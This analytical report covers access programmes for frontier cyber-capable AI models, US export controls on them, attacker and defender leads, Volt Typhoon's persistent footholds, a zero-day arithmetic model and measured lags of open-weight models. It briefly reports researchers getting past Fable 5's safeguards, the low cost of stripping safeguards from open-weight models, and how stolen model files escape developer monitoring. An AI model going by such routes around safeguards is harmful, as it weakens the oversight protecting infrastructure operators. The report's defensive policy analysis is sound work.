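Industrial operators have many of these weaknesses. The industrial security firm Dragos reported serious findings about remote access in 49% of its 2025 service reports and identified internet-facing systems in 53%, according to its *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*. These figures cover only Dragos's clients, who may differ from other operators, and an outsider cannot necessarily control an internet-facing system. But on 2 June eight US agencies warned that intruders were breaking into fuel-tank gauges exposed to the internet. Propelex's *Default Credentials Are Still the OT Threat Model in 2026* (2026) lists changing default passwords among the agencies' main recommendations.

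Some of the equipment is insecure by design. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) reports at least one trivial weakness in each of the 45 families of industrial products examined, which came from ten major vendors. Dale Peterson, an industrial security specialist, writes that more than 90% of the protocols used to communicate with industrial controllers do not check who sent a command. Anyone who can reach such a controller over the network can stop it.

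If a vendor designed a controller to accept commands from anyone on its network, there is no mistake for a frontier model to find or for the vendor to patch, even if defenders get the model early. The practical protection is to keep strangers off the network, and an operator can start doing that without AI. This weakens the argument that defenders win by finding flaws first, because that argument assumes attackers need those flaws.

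The usual reply is Meserole's point that cheaper automation makes weakly defended operators worth attacking. Suppose a criminal expects to extort an average of $500 from each small waterworks with an exposed controller, and an expert's time costs $2,000 per site. The attacks would lose money. A model that cuts the cost to $50 per site would make them profitable, even though the waterworks are no less secure than before.

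There are early signs of this. On 19 August, CISA and other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts to interfere with Siemens industrial controllers. Forkast notes that the scripts did not rely on a newly discovered flaw. Dragos likewise saw no new class of attack in an intrusion at a Mexican water utility. But it found that AI had cut the time to build the attackers' tools from days or weeks to hours, according to VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*.

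The reply is convincing about AI in general but much less so about a lead of a few months, because neither case shows that attackers needed the newest model. CyberScoop points out that older commercial models and open-source models can already exploit common weaknesses. If those models can find a default password and write a script, withholding a better one will not protect the waterworks.

A lead matters more for operators who have already dealt with the basics. A large power company that has isolated its controllers and replaced its default passwords leaves an intruder few easy ways in. The intruder may then need an unknown flaw and a working exploit for it, and Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at building exploits.

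## The case that unequal access leaves some operators and countries more exposed

A power company that has already secured its passwords and remote connections can benefit from an advanced model only if it has access to one. Critics of the access programmes argue that developers left out many organisations that run essential services, and that the US government then made access depend on nationality. In the weak version of this complaint, a bank with early access repairs its systems, and a waterworks without it falls behind the bank but is no easier to break into than before. In the strong version, the waterworks becomes less safe than if nobody had had early access.

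### Who got access and when

Anthropic's first group of about 50 partners, announced in April 2026, centred on large technology and finance companies. By May, suppliers of operational technology (OT) and their industry groups were complaining in meetings that they had been left out of Project Glasswing. *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026), the original report, relies on four anonymous sources who had followed those discussions. One of them said that American Water, among the largest US water utilities, had met the White House's cyber office to discuss Mythos. The same person did not think anyone had deliberately excluded OT, and said the people choosing the first members "weren't thinking in those terms".

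Four anonymous sources are weak evidence of how widespread the annoyance was, and two of them said talks about admitting OT firms were already under way. But the suppliers had good reason to worry, because a month earlier a US government advisory had described how Iran-backed hackers disrupted control systems made by Rockwell Automation in several infrastructure sectors.

Anthropic answered part of the complaint on 2 June, when it announced places for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It acknowledged that power, water, health care, communications and hardware had not been well represented in April, and the new group covered all five. Many of the newcomers were vendors whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No local waterworks serves nearly that many, so choosing partners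 by that measure favours the company that makes the pump controllers over the utilities that run them.

The programme seems to have grown little over the summer. In September, Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* put the total at roughly 200 organisations, including NATO, which is about the sum of the April and June groups. Yet Anthropic had written in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also said it intended to expand a separate scheme, its Cyber Verification Program, to give many more organisations Mythos-level skills for specific defensive tasks.

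Outsiders could use the public model, Fable 5, but its filters made it a poor substitute for finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the filters block even ambiguous requests, such as one to find security flaws, and that Anthropic deliberately made them catch many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. A controller manufacturer outside Glasswing that asked Fable 5 to check its own code could therefore get a response from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

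### How an outsider could end up less safe

The strong version of the complaint needs a mechanism that makes an outsider worse off, and critics can point to several.

A patch can leave operators who cannot install it quickly more exposed. Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in a controller that no attacker knew about, and the maker publishes a patch. A waterworks that cannot stop its pumps to install the patch until spring now has a publicly known weakness. How much this matters depends on how quickly operators install patches and how likely attackers were to find the flaw anyway.

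This is an increase in risk, but exclusion causes little of it. The waterworks would face the same wait even if it had Mythos on its own computers. It lacks the early warning that would let it filter traffic to the controller, or disconnect the controller, before the patch became public. Glasswing partners share information with one another, so membership might provide that warning.

Attackers may also move to softer targets. Imagine 100 utilities with equal defences and a criminal gang that attacks 20 of them a year, so each has a one-in-five chance of being attacked that year. Fifty then join an access programme and become too difficult to be worth attacking. If the gang keeps up its pace, the programme doubles the risk to each of the other 50, to two in five, even though their own defences haven't changed. But this applies only to criminals who will take money from any utility. A foreign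 military that wants to cut power to one port gains nothing by attacking a different town, and some gangs may give up when easy targets become scarce.

Weaknesses at one company can also expose others. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists remote access by vendors, shared dependencies and poorly separated networks among the existing weak points of industrial operators. If a pump supplier logs in to 300 waterworks to maintain their controllers, an intruder who breaks into the supplier may be able to reach all 300. Excluding suppliers therefore leaves members exposed too. American Water could have the best model available and still be vulnerable through a small contractor without it. The contractor's weakness existed before Glasswing, though, so the danger grows only if attackers respond to stronger utilities by targeting their contractors.

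Losing access is a different problem, because it hurts organisations that already had it. A hospital that cancels its contract with human testers because a model does the work better would be worse off if it then lost the model than if it had never used it. Until June 2026 this worry was mostly hypothetical.

### Washington's two interventions

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify. A developer can let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work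 with officials to choose those partners. The public may have to wait much longer, since the partners' early access comes first.

That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The order also gave the cyber security agency CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, make it easier for local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks to get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The clause sets no budget and no number of operators to be helped. A separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, was to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, which could give excluded operators some of the warning they lack.

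Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took a much harder line. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been out for three days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the letter as an order to suspend access by any foreign national, but legally it was a licence requirement. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it suspended access for everyone.

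The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to use one. When Anthropic investigated, it found that weaker models, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could also write the demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but the US government's AI testing centre agreed that both the old safeguards and the new ones were extremely strong.

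Lawyers doubted that the letter was valid. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users never receive the model's files or source code, which American export rules normally control. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia but applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department had advised companies three times since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. One customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued. In July a senior Commerce official told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

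A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports, citing a source, that the list had more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them among the largest US corporations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's remaining members, at home and abroad, so Washington still had a say in which foreigners got the model.

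OpenAI received no such letter, but at the government's request it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In April, developers had chosen for themselves who got early access. By the end of June, the US government was influencing that choice at both companies, through a legal order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI.

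The voluntary arrangement followed in August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details, which left US allies unsure what it contained. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the text covers only closed models and does not clearly define which of them count as state of the art or as a security risk. An operator that is refused a model therefore has no published rule to appeal to. The arrangement also does not cover Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which both attackers and excluded defenders can download.

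### How other governments sought access

The European Union had to negotiate for months. The first EU body that Anthropic agreed to admit was its cyber security agency, ENISA, which advises member states and does not run power stations. European Commission officials flew to San Francisco to argue for access. By 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider* (2026) had reported that an offer was coming, but the two sides still had to agree on conditions, and the American controls came during those talks. The Commission confirmed only in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. Neither did Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original model, according to an insider cited by Techzine.

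Competition between developers gave Europe an alternative while it waited for Anthropic's Mythos. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who handled the talks for OpenAI, offered the company's cyber model to the Commission and spoke of defending Europe's institutions and utilities. At the start of July the Commission said it had GPT-5.5-Cyber but was still waiting for Mythos. By September ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as well, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. However, both developers are American, and the US government can restrict either of them.

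Other countries had less to bargain with. Omran Sharaf, a senior Emirati official, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in setting the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). A few Indian organisations joined Glasswing in June, according to the Free Press Journal, which could not name them (*Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*). Anthropic's June announcement did not list the 15 or more countries involved, so the public record does not show whether they included any of the poorest states.

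Some governments and companies are trying to depend less on American developers. The bank BNP Paribas and the French AI company Mistral began work on a European alternative to Mythos, and The Next Web expected them to continue even after ENISA got access. The Commission and ENISA are drafting a plan for European access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. Other countries are turning to open-weight models. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and China's Huawei promotes DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America.

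No foreign government can switch off an open-weight model, which is a clear advantage for these countries, but open-weight models were weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits. Regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia focus mainly on local languages and needs, so they are poor substitutes for a model that can test a power company's software.

### Proposals for public rules

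The examples of Singapore and Huawei come from *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel argues that governments and developers have begun to treat access as a matter of national security, which takes it out of ordinary political debate and leaves it to a few people in Washington and Silicon Valley. Hurel accepts that there are good reasons to check users and to give some more access than others, but objects that outsiders cannot see who sets the levels or by what criteria, and that an organisation denied a given level of access has no recourse.

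Hurel expects three consequences. Each developer will invent its own levels of access, so the system will fragment. Foreign countries will be excluded and will look elsewhere, including to China. And without a common standard, each developer will have to bargain on its own with the US government, which will make it easier for the government to shape what the company sells. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can also demand access to a model, but under published legal powers, whereas the American threshold is secret.

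Hurel proposes agreeing on shared terms and minimum disclosure first, because formal standards take years. A phrase such as "trusted partner" would have to mean a technical level of access, with published criteria for getting it. Hurel would also apply old principles of computer security, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it after a set time. By that standard, the government should explain in the executive order why it needs 30 days with a model.

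Aspen Digital published a more practical plan, "Responsible Advanced Access", modelled on the way software flaws are disclosed. Early on, security researchers sometimes published flaws without warning, and software makers sometimes denied the flaws or threatened the researchers. Common rules then gave makers time to fix flaws and gave honest researchers some legal protection. "Responsible Advanced Access" proposes common rules for access to models too, and sets out five questions that public rules should answer. Anthropic's June announcement and Lutnick's second letter answer only some of them.

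| Question | Aspen Digital's answer | What was public about Glasswing in June |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations whose failure would endanger security, the economy or the public, or whose technology is likely to yield useful findings. The criteria and application process are public | Partners whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, with no full list of criteria |
| What must members do? | Handle the model securely, test in a structured way, and share lessons promptly | Meet Anthropic's security requirements. Members also share findings and methods |
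| How does access widen? | In phases, so that repairs can begin before the ability spreads | Essential services, open-source maintainers and safety testers come next, with no dates |
| Who coordinates? | Existing public-private bodies, including councils for each infrastructure sector | Anthropic, in close contact with the US government |
| Who defines the rules? | Published terms of use, with known penalties for misuse | For Mythos 5, the Commerce Secretary could also change the list of approved users at will |

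The paper comes entirely from employees of Comcast, a large US cable and internet company that would be a strong candidate for early access under the paper's own criteria. This does not invalidate its questions, and Comcast's position may help explain the paper's attention to competition. If a developer admits one telecoms company and not its rival, the admitted company can advertise better security. The paper's most persuasive point is that no developer knows all the software that runs in power stations, phone networks and banks, so a developer that decides alone who gets access will probably overlook whole classes of equipment. That fits the OT suppliers' account of what happened in April.

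Public criteria would not give a small waterworks the staff to use a model. A slow committee, a problem Hurel also raises, could leave defenders waiting while attackers' models improve. The case for both proposals is stronger on fairness and accountability than on safety, because neither measures whether excluded operators suffered more break-ins.

### What the developers reply

In June, Anthropic told its critics that it could not yet admit everyone safely, because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level skills generally. Each additional member is also another place from which access could leak. If each member independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder use its account, the chance of at least one such leak in a year would be about 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200, and a leak would be almost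 certain with 2,000.

The figures overstate the case for a small programme, because someone who steals an account can use the model but does not have a copy of it. The developer can notice unusual use and close the account, which may limit the thief to a few days. The benefits of a programme also grow with its membership. Some organisations are more likely to leak access than others, so a programme can admit a careful controller manufacturer without admitting every utility that buys its products.

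Developers also reply that members' repairs to shared software protect outsiders, but those repairs do not help a utility whose controllers come from a supplier outside the programme. If one supplier's repair protects thousands of utilities, the developers' argument is a reason to admit suppliers early, which Anthropic partly did in June.

Sceptics in the industry think the fuss about membership distracts from better uses of time. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that security experts told OT operators they do not need Mythos. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior cyber official at the FBI, said in the Nextgov/FCW report that firms that get the model still have to decide where to start and which flaws to repair first.

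### Evidence that could separate the claims

The June shutdown is weak evidence of what happens when defenders lose a model. Members had had Mythos 5 for only three days, hardly long enough to rely on it, and Techzine reported at the time that some also kept the older Mythos Preview throughout. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cyber and technology companies, not a rise in successful attacks. The episode does show that a government can remove a defensive tool from its allies, and from its own companies, in one evening.

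A better test of the developers' claim about shared repairs would compare excluded utilities whose controllers come from admitted suppliers with excluded utilities whose controllers come from other suppliers. If repairs spread, the first group should have fewer exploitable flaws after normal maintenance. To test whether attackers move to easier targets, researchers would need to check whether attacks on excluded operators rose faster in sectors where many of their peers had joined. A rise since April would not be enough to show this, because attackers' own models have improved over the same period.

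Both comparisons require a list of members and their joining dates, which Anthropic has not published in full. Evidence on leaks would have to come from the developers' records of stolen and misused accounts. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse, but foreign governments and excluded operators have no similar promise.

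## The case that an attacker gains more from a lead than a defender

Most debate about access programmes is about which defenders should get the best model first, but a hostile state or criminal gang could get it first instead. Its lead might do more harm than an equally long lead for defenders would do good, because an intruder can use a few months' advantage to gain hidden access that lasts after everyone else has caught up.

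### How an attacker could get ahead

A government could use a model from a laboratory in its own country before anyone else. The United States is best placed to do this, and the June executive order already allows for it. China could do something similar if one of its laboratories took the lead. The House committees on Homeland Security and the Chinese Communist Party noted in a November 2026 report that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

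An attacker without such a laboratory could steal a model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt list theft of a model's files, distillation and unauthorised access as risks that could give foreign or criminal groups restricted abilities, but they report no actual theft. A thief with the files could run the model on private computers, where the developer could not monitor or stop its use. Refusals would be a small obstacle, since the committees put the cost of removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. The thief would have no lead over the developer and its chosen partners, but would have one over everyone else, including most water utilities.

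A thief might not need the model if they could steal the data that access programmes produce. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to help protect this data, which could include lists of flaws in federal networks. Anyone who copied part of Project Glasswing's backlog of unrepaired flaws would get a supply of zero-days without paying to find them.

### What attackers are known to have done with AI

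Meserole told Congress in June that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used advanced AI agents to study targets, break in, move through networks and steal data. In autumn 2025 an attacker developed the first known malware that uses a general-purpose model to write malicious functions on demand. Criminals with little skill have also profited from AI, partly by selling ransomware it wrote for them.

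This shows that state-linked groups find the tools useful, but not that they had better models than their victims or needed AI to break in.

In late September and early October 2026, an intruder breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese AI tool for security testing that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The committee calls this an early warning. But the tool was open-source and anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so their origin does not identify the attacker. The banks could have used the same software to test their own systems first, so the attacker's advantage came more from adopting it sooner than from having a better model.

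Claims about AI-enabled sabotage by states rest mostly on inference. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July exercise in which members of Congress practised responding to simulated Chinese attacks on US infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. Such an exercise can reveal weaknesses in the response, but it is not evidence that China has used AI for such attacks.

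### Why an attacker's lead might last longer

An attacker needs only one working route into a network, so a defender has to close every practical one. If a power company has 40 exploitable weaknesses and repairs 38, an intruder can still get in through either of the other two.

Attackers also face fewer delays. They need no maintenance shutdown or safety approval, can use an exploit the day it works, and are not much concerned if it crashes a few machines elsewhere first. An attacker can therefore spend nearly all of a six-month lead breaking in, while a defender may spend much of it waiting to install a patch.

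An attacker needs only one way in, but this advantage shrinks once they are inside. To reach equipment such as pumps, an intruder must usually take several more steps, and a defender who notices any of them can respond. If there were five steps, each with an independent 20% chance of detection, the intruder would get through all five unnoticed only about a third of the time. The chance to catch an intruder at these later steps helps a large power company with a security team on duty day and night, but not a small utility where nobody is watching.

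### Volt Typhoon and hidden footholds

A foothold is access that an intruder keeps inside a network for later use. The best-known examples in infrastructure are those of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. The main official account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory that CISA, the NSA, the FBI and other agencies issued in February 2024. It reports confirmed intrusions at several organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, and signs that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years, ten times as long as a six-month lead.

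Patching the flaw that let Volt Typhoon in would not necessarily have removed the group. According to CISA, it logged in with stolen accounts and used software already on the victims' computers, so its activity looked like ordinary work by staff. It also returned to steal fresh passwords. At one organisation, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war. After getting into accounts, the intruders did little except study the network and preserve their access, whereas spies normally collect information. In one confirmed case they had moved into a control system and could have reached another. Some victims were small organisations with limited security that provided critical services to larger ones, so an attacker may value a small utility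 because larger organisations depend on it.

Later operations against Volt Typhoon have not ended its campaign. In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its traffic. The disruption made the group's work harder but did not remove it from the organisations it had already entered.

The US intelligence agencies' annual assessment for 2025 named the campaign, MeriTalk reported, but BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* points out that this year's edition does not. US agencies still describe China as preparing access for future attacks, so the omission doesn't show that the intruders have left. In April, CISA and partners in countries including Britain, Germany and Japan warned that Volt Typhoon and similar groups were still using hijacked home and office devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US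 Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). Jones (2026) reports in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* that in August US authorities disrupted another China-backed operation, which had targeted essential sectors and federal agencies for years.

The most detailed recent account comes from Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the US telecoms firm Lumen. On 28 October, it described a system it calls Silent Train, which Volt Typhoon has used since late 2023. Volt Typhoon links hijacked devices into a chain, works through it for about four hours on average, then takes it apart. It can build a new chain in less than two minutes. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy and rail organisations.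 Citing unnamed sources, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that the victims also included utilities and Energy Department facilities.

The number of remaining footholds is unknown. Michael Horka, who led the Lumen research, warned that the findings were not a complete census, and victims who were notified may since have removed the intruders. Neither the 2024 advisory nor Kapko's report mentions AI, so the campaign is evidence of how long footholds can last, not of what a better model would add. A better model would most likely increase the scale of such campaigns. Volt Typhoon studied each organisation closely and adapted its methods to it, which takes skilled people a long time. If a model could do most of that work, the same group could maintain footholds in many more utilities.

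### Saving zero-days for later

An attacker can also keep newly found flaws secret until it needs them. Garfinkel and Dafoe write in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that many governments and criminal organisations are believed to do this. Their example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which used four zero-days in Windows.

A better model could make such a store much larger. If a hostile state had run OpenAI's Linux project first, it could have kept all 588 previously unknown flaws for itself.

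A stored zero-day can lose its value without warning, because somebody else may find and fix the flaw. Suppose an attacker collects 200 zero-days during a lead, and defenders with an equally good model find and patch 120 of the same flaws over the following year. The attacker then has 80 that still work on machines with up-to-date software. Using a zero-day can also expose it, since an investigator who studies the attack may discover the flaw. An attacker near the end of a lead therefore has a reason to use some zero-days quickly to plant footholds, which can remain after the flaws are fixed.

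### How attack and defence scale

If AI keeps improving the abilities of both sides, the attacker's advantage may not last. Garfinkel and Dafoe, then at Oxford University, argue that growth in investment on both sides tends to help attackers at first and defenders later. They give the example of a border wall. Building it along half the border does little, because the enemy can go round it, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value.

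Their model of zero-days works in a similar way. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and each side's discoveries are random and independent of the other's. A flaw is useful to the attacker as a zero-day only if the defender has missed it. The expected number of zero-days is therefore

A × (N − D) / N.

This holds until one side has found every flaw. For a program with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

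| Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender finds | Expected zero-days for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 20 | 8 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 60 | 60 | 24 |
| 70 | 60 | 28 |
| 60 | 70 | 18 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools give the attacker more zero-days. The number of zero-days peaks when each side finds half the flaws. After that, it falls because the defender also finds most of the flaws the attacker finds.

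Under the same formula, a lead helps the attacker more than the defender while both sides find fewer than half the flaws, and helps the defender more after that. If each side has found 10 flaws, an attacker who finds 10 more gains nine zero-days, while a defender who finds 10 more removes only one. If each has found 60, an attacker who finds 10 more gains four zero-days, while a defender who finds 10 more removes six.

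Different kinds of software are probably at different points on this curve. Mythos Preview found very little in the well-checked code of curl, so defenders may be well past the halfway point there. Wetzels and colleagues found many trivial weaknesses in industrial equipment, so defenders seem to be much less far along there. A hostile state with a better model might therefore gain little against curl but a great deal against pump controllers.

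Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplifications do not all favour the same side. Two parties with similar AI models may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the extreme case where both find flaws in the same order, an attacker who finds 20 while the defender finds 10 has 10 zero-days instead of 18. But Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear. If programmers introduce flaws faster than defenders can find them, defenders may never get past the halfway point.

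The most important assumption for infrastructure is that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. If each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws but a waterworks has installed patches for only 30, the attacker can exploit about 63 flaws there, compared with nine if every flaw the defender found had been patched. Most of the 63 are no longer zero-days, because the defender knows about them, but they still let an intruder in. AI on both sides could therefore make office software safer while leaving operators that patch slowly in the phase that favours attackers.

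### What weakens the attacker's position

Defenders who catch up can use the new models to search for intruders. Meserole told Congress that AI agents can sort through large amounts of security data, pick out suspicious patterns and quickly write rules to detect new attack methods. This could help against a group like Volt Typhoon, whose logins look normal individually but may look odd over several months.

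Such a search depends on records that the utility kept before it had the model. Volt Typhoon selectively deleted logs from machines it had entered, and the 2024 advisory told operators to turn on logging and store the logs in a central system. A utility that does so now can search those logs with a better model next year, even if it has no access to a model today.

Developers can also watch for attackers who use closed models. Anthropic retains Fable 5's traffic for a time, so if a spy used the model to secretly stockpile zero-days, Anthropic would have a temporary record of them. If it noticed in time, it could close the account and report the flaws to the software's makers. Monitoring therefore seriously hinders long, secret projects on somebody else's model, but it does nothing about a model that a state built itself or one run from stolen files.

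Causing physical damage also requires knowledge of the particular plant, such as whether a second pump starts automatically when the first one stops. This knowledge probably matters more for sabotage than for extortion, because a gang can demand money after locking only a utility's office computers. A state planning sabotage therefore has a reason to gain access early. Volt Typhoon kept studying its targets after it broke in, and an intruder with several years of access could learn much of what it lacked at the start.

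### What defenders can reverse

An attacker's gains differ in how easily a defender can undo them once the lead is over.

| Attacker's gain | How a defender can undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed model | The developer closes the account | Flaws already found and footholds already planted |
| A copy of a model's files | Nobody can recall it | The copy, though its advantage fades as other models improve |
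| A stored zero-day | The owner installs a patch, even without knowing that anyone had found the flaw | The flaw on every unpatched machine |
| A foothold | The owner finds it, cancels the stolen accounts, and cleans or replaces the affected machines | Anything the intruder copied or learned |
| Knowledge of a plant | The operator changes the equipment or its layout | Most of the knowledge, until the changes are complete |
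| Physical damage | The operator repairs the plant | Deaths, injuries and the cost of lost service |

The theft of information about a plant is easy to overlook because it doesn't damage any equipment. A company can change its passwords in a day, but it replaces its pumps and controllers far less often, so a stolen description of how a pumping station works could be useful to an attacker for years.

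An installed patch can last longer than an attacker's foothold in a network, which is useful only until someone finds it. The attacker's main advantage is speed, and it is greatest against operators who patch slowly and keep few records. It is much smaller against a cloud provider that can repair its own servers in days.

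## How long a lead in AI cyber capability lasts

The advantage of having a model first depends on how soon everyone else gets one as good. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Researchers have since measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, and most estimates for 2026 are between four and seven months.

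To measure the lag, researchers give a new open-weight model a set of hacking tests, find the older closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases. If an open-weight model from October does about as well as a closed model from June, the lag is four months. Anyone who had the closed model on the day it was released had a four-month lead over people who relied on open-weight models.

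The method measures the lag on the day the open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. Suppose an open-weight model appears every four months and always matches the closed models of five months earlier. The lag is five months on release day and grows to nine just before the next release, because the best open-weight model is still the old one. A closed model's lead on a particular skill would therefore last between five and nine months, depending on when in the cycle it first had the skill.

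A state with its own laboratory, or a thief using a stolen account, need not wait for an open-weight model.

### AISI's July comparison

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models' hacking skills since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and compared them with older closed models.

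AISI first tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, analysing a compiled program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suit a technically trained beginner, such as a data analyst, and eight normally require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a lag of four months. V4-Pro equalled a closed model released five months before it.

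AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts inside the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time.

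AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on both kinds of test. In earlier, unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it measured six to ten months.

AISI puts less weight on the range result, partly because it has only a few ranges. The test also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The difference matters to an attacker because a better harness might keep a model on track but would not necessarily supply a missing skill.

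The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures are based on list prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so the actual costs may differ.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not adjust its set-up to maximise their performance. It also warned that the result could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large improvements in April. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models from before those improvements.

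### Kimi K3 in July

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was an early test of whether open-weight models could match the April jumps. Moonshot released it on 16 July, more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested it, and CAISI (2026) published the results a week later.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3's average of 17 steps was well short of the leading US models' 28.5, though well ahead of GLM-5.2's 11. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. One closed model with six successes was a later version of Mythos Preview, which had also completed an industrial range called "Cooling Tower", according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

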